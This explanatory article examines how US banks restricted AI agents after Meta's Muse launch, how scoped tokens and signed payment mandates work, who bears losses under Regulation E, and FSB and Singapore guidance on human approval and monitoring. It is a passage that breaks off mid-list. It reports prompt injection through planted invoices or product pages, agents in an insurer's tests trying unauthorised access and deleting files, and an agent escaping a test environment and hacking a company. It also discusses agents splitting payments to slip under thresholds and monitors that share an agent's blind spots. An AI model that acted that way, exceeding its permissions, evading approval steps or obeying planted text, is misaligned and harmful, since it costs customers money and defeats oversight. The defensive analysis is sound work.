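When an AI agent pays a restaurant's deposit, the money often comes from a bank that has never dealt with the agent's developer. In October 2026, several large US banks said they would keep such agents out of their customers' accounts, and Bank of America said a person should approve any money that leaves. That person is usually the customer, who, unlike reviewers at a bank or an insurer, has no training for the job and may be doing something else while approving payments.

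### Muse and the banks' response

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for adults in the US, on 8 September 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user.

According to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*, Meta's AI agent Muse works on tasks even while the app is closed, but asks the user for approval before it buys anything. Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, then creates a card number for that one purchase, so the shop never sees the real card. Muse can send something to the internet only if a separate program called Sentinel allows it. Muse has no direct access to passwords or card details, and Mint's *Meta launches Muse AI agent* adds that users can view an audit trail of what it has done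 and what it will do next.

ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta delayed the agent's launch after employees testing it found security flaws and ways around its safeguards. Meta says Muse now meets the company's minimum safety threshold but can still make mistakes.

A purchase through Link doesn't require the agent to log in to a bank. The banks objected to customers giving agents their online banking usernames and passwords. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts. Bank of America, Charles Schwab and Citigroup announced restrictions within the next three days. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November, and PNC's will follow on 19 December, according to WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting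 on customer accounts* (2026).

There is still little evidence that agents have harmed customers, and the banks acted before they had many incidents to learn from. On 22 October Axios reported that banks had detected agents inside accounts, some of which had tried to do things their users hadn't asked for or had contacted call centres. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed losses in the Axios and Reuters reports, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, as putting the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few for a broker of Schwab's size.

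### What each bank restricted

The banks took four different measures, which headlines described as a single crackdown. A bank can block agents from logging in. It can give them read-only access, which lets them see balances but not move money. It can let an agent prepare a payment but require a person to authorise it. Or it can write into its terms that whatever the agent does counts as the customer's own act. Such a term is meant to settle in advance who bears the loss, and doesn't stop any payment.

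The table combines the banks' own terms with their public statements, as reported by The National Law Review (2026), The Paypers (2026) and WPXI.

| Bank | What outside agents may do | Who answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read balances through approved data services, but not log in with a customer's password | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority |
| Citigroup | Read limited data through approved services, but not log in or transact | The customer, with an exception for applicable law |
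| Charles Schwab | Nothing by password; read-only connections are in development | Wurster has called this an open question |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits, and a person should authorise money leaving | The bank is still working out rules with agent developers |
| Wells Fargo | Use the account, unless the bank blocks the tool | The customer, whose requests and the agent's may count as the same |
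| PNC | From 19 December, not transact | The customer, according to press reports |

The banks' own terms are less uniform than the news reports suggest. In October Citi said that it did not permit agents to log in, but in the user agreement it updated in November (Citi, 2026), it only cautions customers against using them and sets out the consequences for those who do. Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions, along with anything done by anybody who obtains the password after the customer has given it to an agent. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* concludes that customers are "fully at fault" for an agent's mistakes, but it omits the agreement's exception for applicable law, which could decide some disputes.

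JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website don't ban agents either. An agent must identify itself as one, label its traffic, answer truthfully if the bank asks whether it is human, and stay off the site if the bank tells it to. An agent that logs in with a customer's password and poses as her would break these rules. According to The National Law Review, Chase's new digital agreement, which takes effect in January 2027, will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

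WPXI lists Wells Fargo among the banks that prevent customers from sharing passwords with AI tools. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is less strict, saying that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's and that it reserves the right to block certain tools. The National Law Review describes the full terms more firmly, saying they deem every transaction by an agent authorised.

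Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for human helpers. The *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) lets a customer make her son, for example, a "delegate" who can pay her bills. Any payment he makes counts as authorised, even one she didn't want, unless the law provides otherwise. But the son gets his own username and password, and the bank's tools can restrict him to viewing the account. An agent that uses the customer's password can do everything she can, and the bank's records show its payments as hers. It would be safer to give the agent its own login, with limits on what it can do, as the bank already does for delegates.

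### Security and cheap deposits

The banks have a sound security argument. The National Law Review points out that an agent using a customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. A thief who breaks into the agent developer's systems could steal thousands of these passwords at once. A fraudster might not need a password if he can hide instructions in a web page or invoice that the agent reads, a method known as prompt injection.

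Banks also have a financial motive. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move households' idle cash to better-paying accounts, The Paypers reports. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, or $10 a year on $10,000, compared with $400 at 4%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

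That figure is an upper estimate, because it assumes the banks would pay 3% on every dollar. Some of the money presumably belongs to businesses that keep it there for reasons an assistant wouldn't change. If the banks had to pay on a tenth of it, the cost would be $4.7 billion, still enough to worry a bank's executives. The economist's wider concern was that banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

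Both motives lead to the same restriction, so the restriction alone can't show which one matters more. Amazon, Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out, and they have no deposits to lose, though they may have their own commercial reasons. A better test would be whether a bank allows an agent that has a secure connection and can move up to $5,000 a month, only to the customer's own savings account at another bank. A thief would gain little from taking over this agent, but the first bank would still lose deposits. If the bank refused, its main concern would probably be the deposits.

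So far the banks have mostly offered outside agents read-only connections. That may be reasonable caution two months after they began to act. But PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for sweeping idle cash, so the bank evidently doesn't object to software moving a customer's money if the software belongs to the bank.

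Requiring human approval also serves both motives. It can stop a fraudulent transfer, and it also makes a customer who wants her spare cash moved every month approve twelve transfers a year. If she stops approving them, she loses about $390 a year on $10,000. She can avoid this if the bank lets her approve the whole series once, with a fixed destination and a monthly limit.

The investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), says banks should support agents that customers direct, and he accepts read-only access as an interim step. His example is American Express's authorised connection in Muse, which lets users grant, limit and withdraw access.

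### Limited access instead of a shared password

Scoped access is the technical term for letting an agent do some things and not others. It usually works like this:

1. The agent sends the customer to the bank's own login page, where she enters her password. The agent never sees it.
2. She chooses what the agent may do, such as read the balance of one account for 90 days.
3. The bank gives the agent a token, a long code that carries only those permissions.
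4. The agent presents the token with every request. The bank records which agent asked, and refuses anything outside the permissions.

A customer who changes her mind can cancel her agent's token and keep her password. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (no more access than the task needs), traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. A token can satisfy the first four, while a shared password does badly on all of them. A token doesn't provide human oversight by itself, so an agent with permission to pay bills can still pay the wrong one.

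Schwab is building its read-only connections with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. IBTimes UK notes that the standard doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to set and enforce that limit itself. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let companies recognize when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A company would still have to decide what the agent may do.

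US law doesn't yet settle whether banks must provide such connections. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required the largest banks, from April 2026, to share account data with services a customer had authorised. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review. It is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. The rule covers data, so even a strong version might not require a bank to make payments an agent requests.

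Read-only access may be enough for many people. An agent that sees $8,000 sitting idle can suggest an account that pays 4%, and the customer can make the transfer herself. But the agent can still leak what it reads, and a bank statement can reveal a medical condition or a divorce.

### A washing machine, bought now or later

Payments need a different kind of permission, because access to an account doesn't show which purchase the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses mandates that the customer signs digitally with a secret key, typically stored on her phone. If anyone changes a detail of the mandate, the signature no longer matches, as with the approval code on the $240 refund.

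Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, give the agent a token in place of the card number. The token works only for that agent and within set limits.

A customer whose washing machine breaks down could choose a new one with her AI agent tonight, or tell the agent to wait for the November sales.

| | She approves the purchase tonight | She approves it in advance |
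|---|---|---|
| Item | One particular machine | Any freestanding machine that holds at least 8 kg |
| Amount | Exactly $640, with delivery | No more than $600, with delivery |
| Payee | The shop that made the offer | Either of two named shops |
| Expiry | 15 minutes | Midnight on 30 November |
| Purchases | One | One |

If she buys tonight, the agent fills a cart at the shop. In the protocol's original version, the shop signs the cart first, committing itself to the item and the price. She then sees the cart on her phone and also signs it. A third record shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part and she was present.

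If she approves in advance, she signs the limits. At 2 a.m. on 27 November, one of the shops cuts the price of a 9 kg machine to $579. The agent fills the cart, and the payment system checks it against her limits. The price, shop and date fit, so the sale goes through while she is asleep. The record for her bank shows that she was not present, so the bank might examine the payment more closely.

Both mandates stop several kinds of error. If malware redirects the payment to another account, the payee no longer matches. If a bug adds a $90 warranty to tonight's cart, the amount is wrong. If the agent mistakenly tries to buy a second machine, the mandate has already been used up. These checks don't depend on the customer's attention or on how capable the agent is, as long as the agent can't interfere with the system that enforces them.

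But a purchase can have a permitted amount, a permitted payee and a valid signature, and still be a bad choice within the mandate's limits. The $579 machine might be 65 cm deep when the space under her worktop is 60 cm. The other shop might have been selling the same machine for $520. A manufacturer could have planted text on the product page to steer shopping agents towards a model that often breaks down.

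She might spot the wrong depth if she were present, but only if the cart showed it and she remembered to measure. She could add "no deeper than 60 cm" to the mandate in advance. Each limit rules out one kind of bad choice, but she has to think of it first, and the things she forgets to mention are the most likely to go wrong.

The right to return the machine may protect her better than either approval. Link's purchase protections for Muse cover lost and damaged items, some price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. They would help if the machine was genuine but overpriced, a purchase no mandate would have stopped. They would help less with a non-refundable hotel room or a bank transfer, so those need tighter limits.

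Open-ended mandates carry the most risk. If a customer lets her agent spend $200 a week at any shop until she cancels, she has approved up to $10,400 over a year. A fraudster who took over the agent could spend $200 on gift cards every week. If the mandate expires after four weeks, she can lose at most $800 before she has to review it.

A signed mandate is also evidence that can help or hurt the customer. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that under card network rules, a bank that reimburses a cardholder can pass the loss back to the shop unless the shop proves that she authorised the purchase. The shop can't easily prove that when software did the buying. A mandate provides the proof. It also helps the customer if the agent went over her limit, because the limit is on record. But if the agent bought a machine that doesn't fit, the mandate shows that she agreed to the purchase.

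### Who pays under Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. But if she gave that person her "access device", which can be a card or a username and password, his transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. The regulation's official commentary applies this even if he exceeds the authority she gave him, so a woman who lends her brother her card and PIN to take out $100 is liable if he takes $400.

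Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool and find that she initiated the transfer herself, or it could treat the agent's developer as the person who received her password. The customer would probably bear the cost of an ordinary mistake in both cases, but the results could differ when a criminal is involved.

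| What happened | Under Citi's terms | Under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a bill and pays $900 instead of $90 | Authorised | Probably authorised |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's developer and takes $2,000 | Authorised | Probably unauthorised, because she never gave the thief her password |
| A fake invoice tricks the agent into paying a criminal | Authorised | Unclear |
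| The agent pays a bill after she has told the bank to stop accepting its instructions | The clause on agents doesn't mention cancellation | Unauthorised, if she got no benefit |

The fake invoice is the hardest case. The bank can argue that she gave the agent her password and that it exceeded its authority, as the brother did with the card. She can reply that the criminal initiated the transfer through the agent. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a criminal obtains the access device by fraud, but this criminal only wrote an invoice and never obtained the device.

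Citi's contract looks weakest when a password is stolen. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, doesn't let an agreement waive the rights it gives consumers, and it requires the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised. If a court decides that the thief's transfer was unauthorised, calling it authorised in the user agreement shouldn't change the result. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal protections.

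Citi also says it has no responsibility to investigate whether an agent had authority. But when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, Regulation E requires the bank to investigate, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime. The bank may still conclude that she has no claim.

A customer's loss from unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly she reports the problem. It is at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 if she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she can be liable for the full amount of later ones. A customer who leaves her bills to an agent may not be reading her statements, so she could lose this protection even if the agent makes no mistakes.

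A separate rule for credit cards, Regulation Z, usually caps the customer's loss at $50, and the card networks often waive even that. Neither protection helps much if the purchase counts as authorised. The retailer Target now classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, as the banks do.

News reports confusingly use "unauthorised" in two senses. Banks had not authorised most of the agents Axios described, although customers had given them their passwords. A banking source told Reuters that such activity can't automatically be called unauthorised, because the customers had shared their passwords. A payment can break the bank's access rules and still count as the customer's own, which is the worst combination for the customer.

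Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Congress is still debating liability for agents. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need clarifying. It also advises banks to make sure they can act on a cancellation, for example by recording the agent's name and resetting the customer's login. For now, a customer who wants to stop an agent should change her password to protect her money and tell the bank in writing to protect her claim.

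### Principles from six banks

Three weeks before Dimon's announcement, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for shopping and paying through AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the principles aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid, while keeping transactions safe. The banks warned that criminals could impersonate agents or take them over, and that some providers might steer payments towards methods with weaker safeguards.

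Most usefully, the banks say that liability is unclear when things go wrong and that the process for settling disputes leaves out some of the companies involved. If the agent buys a washing machine that doesn't fit, the customer complains to her bank, the bank turns to the shop, and the shop proves that it sold what the agent ordered. The agent's developer, whose software made the mistake, may have no part in the dispute, so it has less reason to improve the software than if it shared the loss.

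Banks also have an interest in this, since they don't bear any loss that moves to a developer. None of the six signatories is a developer or a retailer, and JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo did not sign. Bank of America did, and its response in October was closer to the spirit of the principles than a plain block would have been. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

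### How well customers approve payments

Most people don't yet want an agent to pay without them. In a PYMNTS survey, half of Americans had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% would let an agent both shop and pay. Another PYMNTS survey found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. Few respondents can have used such agents much, and people may become less cautious after an agent has repeatedly bought what they wanted.

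An approval step built into an agent works only if the agent requests approval. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says in Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* that Muse checks with the user before doing anything sensitive and needs confirmation for purchases, but he doesn't give a success rate. Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have, according to its January 2025 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). Newer agents may well be more reliable, but even a 2% failure rate would mean two unapproved payments in every hundred that needed approval.

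The customer then has to notice what is wrong. If an agent asks 92% of the time and the customer stops 60% of the bad requests she sees, as people did in the permission experiment described earlier, together they stop about 55%. She could catch far fewer after seeing many requests. In the programming tests that Hyrax summarised, the catch rate dropped to about 5% after 50 or more requests in a session. A household agent that asked ten times a day would reach 50 requests in five days, though with breaks in between.

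Shoppers may not handle approval requests the way programmers do. A payment request shows a shop and a sum, which most people understand better than a computer command, and the money is their own. But a programmer is at work and thinking about the task, while a customer may get the request on a crowded train, hours after she last thought about the purchase.

An approval request from the bank reaches the customer even if the agent fails to ask, and a hacked agent can't suppress it. The bank sees only the amount and the payee, so its request can help her catch a transfer to a stranger but not an appliance that won't fit. The agent has her instructions and can show her the measurements. But if the agent, the password manager, the shop and the bank each require separate approval, she will soon approve all four requests without reading them.

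Asking a customer to approve fewer payments could protect her better. Suppose her agent makes 60 payments a month, of which two $15 payments and one $600 payment are wrong. If it asks about all 60 and she catches 20% of the mistakes, she loses $504 on average. If it asks only about the five payments above $200 and she catches 60% of those mistakes, she loses $270 on average, including the two $15 mistakes she wasn't asked about. The second arrangement is better if she catches more than 21% of the large mistakes. An agent could evade the threshold by splitting $600 into four payments of $150, so the bank should also check the monthly total paid to each payee.

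## AI agents inside banks: rules on when they must ask

A bank can control its own AI agents much more tightly than the agents its customers bring. It can give each of its own agents a separate login, decide which systems the agent may reach and choose which actions need a person's approval. Two non-binding documents from 2026 offer guidance on which actions should need approval. One comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), developed the other with a group of financial firms.

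### Six forms of oversight

The FSB released a draft for comment in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Each contains 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the tenth covers human oversight. The draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists six common forms of it:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves every decision the AI makes. The FSB's example is a health insurance claim.
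- Human-on-the-loop: the AI works alone, and a person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong, such as when software detects that a chatbot's customer is frustrated.
- AI-in-the-loop: AI watches for trouble and raises alerts, and people decide how to respond.
- Human-in-command: people decide how much freedom the AI has and set its limits. The FSB intends this for highly autonomous systems such as agents.
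- Kill switch: a person can shut the system down, or hand its work back to staff in stages.
- Contestability: people can appeal against what the AI decided, for example when a lender refuses them a loan.

Only the first form guarantees that a person sees a payment before the bank sends it. A kill switch can stop further wrong payments but doesn't reverse those already made, and an appeal helps only the people who file one.

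Even the first form can become a formality, as it did when doctors signed insurance refusals in bulk. The FSB therefore asks for reviewers with enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". In the draft, it suggests judging reviewers on the quality of their decisions, tracking when they override the AI, and using those overrides to improve the software and the review. It also wants people other than a system's designers to monitor it after launch, since the designers may be slow to see its faults.

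The draft adds firmer controls for agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value. It can also keep the agent out of the payment system, so that a person has to make each payment. Every agent should have its own identifier. The firm should define which actions are forbidden and which need approval, including any step outside the agent's original task.

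### Three supplier payments

Suppose a bank has an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers. One morning it prepares three payments:

- $8,000 to a printing firm that the bank has used for years
- $8,000 to a cleaning company whose bank details changed last week
- $400,000 to the firm that maintains the bank's cash machines, also a long-standing supplier

If the bank sets a single threshold of $50,000, the agent will ask people to approve only the payment for the cash machines, even though the payment to the cleaning company is the most suspicious. A criminal who poses as a supplier and sends in new bank details can collect every later payment until the real supplier complains about missing payments.

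The FSB's final version puts more emphasis on risks like this one. It now tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Besides the amount, such triggers can include changed bank details, a new supplier or a duplicate invoice. A bank could have chosen these triggers under the draft, which suggested approval for high-risk actions in general, but many firms would probably have set only a value threshold because that is easier.

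The table shows what different triggers might be worth, using invented monthly figures and $40 an hour for staff. In this example, money that reaches a fraudster is lost, but established suppliers normally return an overpayment. A wrong $8,000 payment to an established supplier therefore costs the bank only $150 in staff time. A wrong $400,000 payment costs $100,000 on average, because a few suppliers will dispute the correction or go bankrupt.

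| Payment | Number a month | Wrong | Loss without a check | Loss that a check prevents | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000, usual details | 2,000 | 4 | $600 | $360 | $4,000 |
| $8,000, changed details | 40 | 2 | $16,000 | $14,400 | $400 |
| $400,000, usual details | 10 | 1 every ten months | $10,000 | $6,000 | $200 |

With the value threshold alone, the bank spends $200 a month and prevents $6,000 of losses. Also reviewing payments with changed details costs another $400 and prevents $14,400 more. Reviewing the 2,000 ordinary payments would cost 11 times as much as it saved. The best arrangement here has people review 50 of the 2,050 payments, or about one in 40.

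These savings depend on what the reviewers do. The table assumes they stop 90% of the frauds involving changed details by spending 15 minutes on each case and phoning the supplier on a number the bank already had. If they phoned the number on the letter that announced the change, they might reach the fraudster. For the $400,000 payment, the table assumes two people spend 15 minutes each and stop 60% of the mistakes. The second person adds little if both just read the agent's summary, so they would do better if one compared the invoice with the contract and the other asked the branches whether the cash machines had been serviced.

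Keeping the agent out of the payment system would protect the bank if somebody hijacked the agent. But a person would then have to enter all 2,050 payments, which is slow and brings back typing errors. Manual entry makes more sense for the ten largest payments.

### From "synthetic employees" to unpredictable software

In the draft, the FSB also suggested that firms adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped this advice in October. CNA reports that firms should instead recognise that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

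The comparison with employees has some practical value, since an agent, like a new clerk, needs its own login, a defined job and a supervisor. But the comparison could mislead a bank about how an agent earns trust. If a clerk makes 500 payments without a mistake, her manager can reasonably raise her limit, because she will be much the same person next month. An agent with the same record might run on a different model by then. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent should therefore lose any freedom it has earned when its model, tools or instructions change, until the bank has tested it again.

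Agents can also misread an instruction that a clerk would understand. Suppose a manager writes, "Clear the overdue invoices by Friday." A clerk would know to leave out an invoice that the bank is disputing with a builder. An agent might clear it by paying the builder or by marking it as cancelled. A spending limit might catch the payment but not the cancellation, so the bank also needs a rule that the agent must ask before changing its records.

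Attackers can exploit agents in ways that would not work on most employees. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. CNA notes that real incidents had also alarmed policymakers. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that can get around restrictions might also get around its instruction to ask for approval, so the approval step has to be outside the agent, as it was for the hotel refund.

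DIGIT describes the 12 practices as voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risks. But the June draft strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them, so a supervisor could still ask a bank that ignores them to explain why.

### Singapore's check before each action

MAS and its partners published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is not regulatory guidance and does not anticipate future policy or set out what supervisors expect.

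SAFR covers agents that can act, not those that only make recommendations for a person to review. Possible uses include starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* presents the framework as a shift from static oversight of models to control at runtime, meaning while the software is running. Testing before launch might show that an agent gets 99.8% of payments right, but the bank can't tell from that result whether the payment to the cleaning company is one of the wrong ones.

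Baker McKenzie divides the framework into three parts: what the agent has authority to do, how the firm assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records the firm keeps. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* describes a set of "governance checkpoints" intended to keep agents within the firm's mandates, policies and risk limits. A bank that built its controls along these lines might handle the payment to the cleaning company like this:

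1. The agent proposes to pay $8,000 to the account on the latest invoice.
2. Control software outside the agent confirms that the agent may pay this supplier and that the amount is below its limit.
3. The software finds that the supplier's bank details changed six days ago, which is a trigger for human review.
4. It records the proposal and the trigger, holds the payment and sends the case to a reviewer.
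5. The reviewer phones the supplier, then releases or cancels the payment. The software records her decision and her reason before any money moves.

The payment to the printing firm would pass the same checks in a fraction of a second and leave a record, but nobody would review the payment. If the agent is allowed to prepare large payments, the software holds the $400,000 payment until two people approve it. If the agent has no authority above $50,000, the software rejects the payment, and staff have to start it themselves.

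A refusal is safer than a request for approval when the reviewer is likely to say yes out of habit, but it costs more because staff then do the agent's work. The bank would probably choose approval for a payment to an established supplier, but it should choose refusal for an instruction to switch off the controls themselves.

Fintech News Singapore reports that firms using SAFR would record decisions before the agent acts. If the agent wrote its own record afterwards, a crash or an intruder could leave a payment with no explanation. Recording first also preserves attempts that the software refused. The bank needs to know if an agent tries 12 times in one night to pay an unknown account, even though it has lost no money.

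However, checking each action separately can miss a series of harmless-looking actions that add up to a harmful one. Suppose the agent reads the fraudster's letter on Monday and updates the cleaning company's bank details. On Tuesday it proposes to pay the account on file. If the software compares the payment only with the supplier's record, the details will match because the agent changed that record on Monday.

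The bank can prevent this by treating Monday's update as a consequential action that needs approval, or by including the date the details last changed in Tuesday's check. The FSB's draft also suggests monitoring an agent's intermediate steps and the systems it uses. An agent that only pays invoices has no reason to edit supplier records, so any such edit should trigger an alert.

An IMF note on AI agents in payments separates three layers: forming an intention, authorising it, and settling the payment. The agent's decisions are probabilistic, so a fraudulent letter might fool it one day and not the next. Payment systems need exact instructions and carry them out as given. If the agent acts on the letter, the authorisation layer is therefore the last chance to stop the payment, and the IMF sees a continuing need for fixed-rule safeguards there.

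### How much to prescribe

The FSB's consultation drew responses from bank associations, AI companies and campaigners, and some of them bear on how firm the guidance should be.

Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, wanted tighter control over what agents may do. In its response, it argues that each department in a bank sees only one component of an agent. The model team checks the model, the security team checks the logins and the data team checks the data, but nobody is responsible for what the whole system is allowed to do. For example, one team might approve a tool that edits supplier records and another a tool that makes payments, without either noticing that together the tools let the agent pay anyone. Certavixx wants firms to assess the entire system that decides and acts, which implies that somebody should approve the agent's combined powers for the whole bank before the agent takes any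 consequential action.

The FSB states in its draft that it does not intend to prescribe how firms adopt AI. That restraint makes sense because a fixed rule is easy to get wrong. If regulators required human approval for every agent payment above $10,000, a fraudulent $8,000 payment would still go through, and criminals would learn to stay below the limit.

A bank that chooses its own triggers for human review has a financial reason to choose few, because review can make up most of the variable cost of running an agent, as McKinsey estimated for customer service. When an agent pays the bank's own suppliers, the bank would bear the losses from weak triggers, so it can probably weigh them against the cost of review reasonably well. The case for a firm rule is stronger where somebody else bears the loss. If an agent freezes a customer's account by mistake, she may be unable to pay her rent,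 while the bank loses almost nothing.

Regulators could require each bank to write down, explain and test its triggers for asking a person, without setting the numbers themselves. For actions that can harm customers, they could add a short list of decisions that always need a person. The FSB's final advice on triggers comes close to the first requirement, but it has no legal force.

Caution about agents can also go too far. Even Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation in the US, commends the FSB in its *Response to Consultation* for observing that not adopting AI can itself create risks, for example in fraud detection. If criminals use AI to write a thousand convincing letters about changed bank details, a bank that relies on clerks to read them all may do worse than one with a well-controlled agent.

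### When people cannot keep up

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* gives the premise behind SAFR, that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Whether this rules out approval depends on the action. A cleaning company's invoice may not be due for 30 days, so the company loses nothing while somebody phones to check it. A mortgage applicant can usually wait a day for a person to read her file, and might prefer that. A trading order may be worthless after a minute, so people have to approve trades in advance by setting limits on what the agent may buy, and keep a kill switch for emergencies.

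Volume is a harder problem. If a large bank's agents made 50,000 payments a day, checking each one for 3 minutes would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working full-time. Longer tasks add to the burden, because an agent that works for four hours may take several hundred steps, and a reviewer who sees only the result will struggle to find a mistake in one of them. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, spoke publicly about plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can work alone for hours. He added that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

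The FSB accepts in its draft that monitoring may need to be continuous, or that AI may have to do it. Suppose 100 of the 50,000 payments are wrong. A second AI system checks them all, flags 90 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 1% of the rest. Staff then have 589 payments to review, which takes about 29 hours, or one working day for four people. If they stop 80% of the 90 wrong payments flagged, they stop 72, and the other 28 of the 100 go through.

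This works only if the monitor doesn't share the agent's weaknesses. If both run on the same model and read the same documents, a forged letter that gets past the agent may also get past the monitor. If the monitor finds only 40 of the 100 wrong payments, staff stop 32 and 68 get through. Staff then check 539 payments instead of 589, a change so small that the bank could lose more than twice as much money without anybody noticing a difference in the workload.

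According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's draft warns that reliance on the same few models could make financial firms behave alike and worsen a downturn. The warning is about firms, but its reasoning also applies to an agent and its monitor within one bank. Using models from two AI providers would help a little. It would help more to give the monitor different evidence, such as the supplier's payment history instead of the letter.

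Some checks don't need AI. A rule that holds any payment to an account less than 30 days old applies however convincing the letter requesting the payment is. It will hold many genuine payments, but it is predictable and an auditor can read it. The bank can use fixed rules for dangers it already knows about and keep the AI monitor for patterns nobody thought to write a rule for, such as an agent that begins to pay one supplier slightly more each week.

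Reviewers can start rubber-stamping well before the volume becomes unmanageable, a risk Certavixx calls "oversight-decay". The four reviewers above face this risk because 499 of the 589 payments they see each day are fine.

The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve what agents recommend, as well as overrides that suggest an agent is badly misaligned with its task. However, a run of approvals takes time to become suspicious. In the supplier example, 5% of the payments to changed details are fraudulent, so a careful reviewer has a 13% chance of seeing only genuine cases in a month's work of 40. The chance falls to 1% only after 90 cases. By then, a reviewer who checked nothing would have let through four or five frauds, worth about $36,000. If the bank instead plants three false changes in a reviewer's queue and she approves all three, it has grounds for suspicion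 within days, without paying out any money on the planted cases.

### The manager who answers for the agent

The FSB's draft leaves final accountability with firms and individuals, even when machines do most of the monitoring. It suggests keeping a written record of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. UK law goes further by attaching legal consequences to such a record.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. Her bank gives the statement to the regulators, who normally have to approve her before she starts the job. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, they can take action against her personally. To do so under the main duty, they have to show three things:

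1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which it happened.
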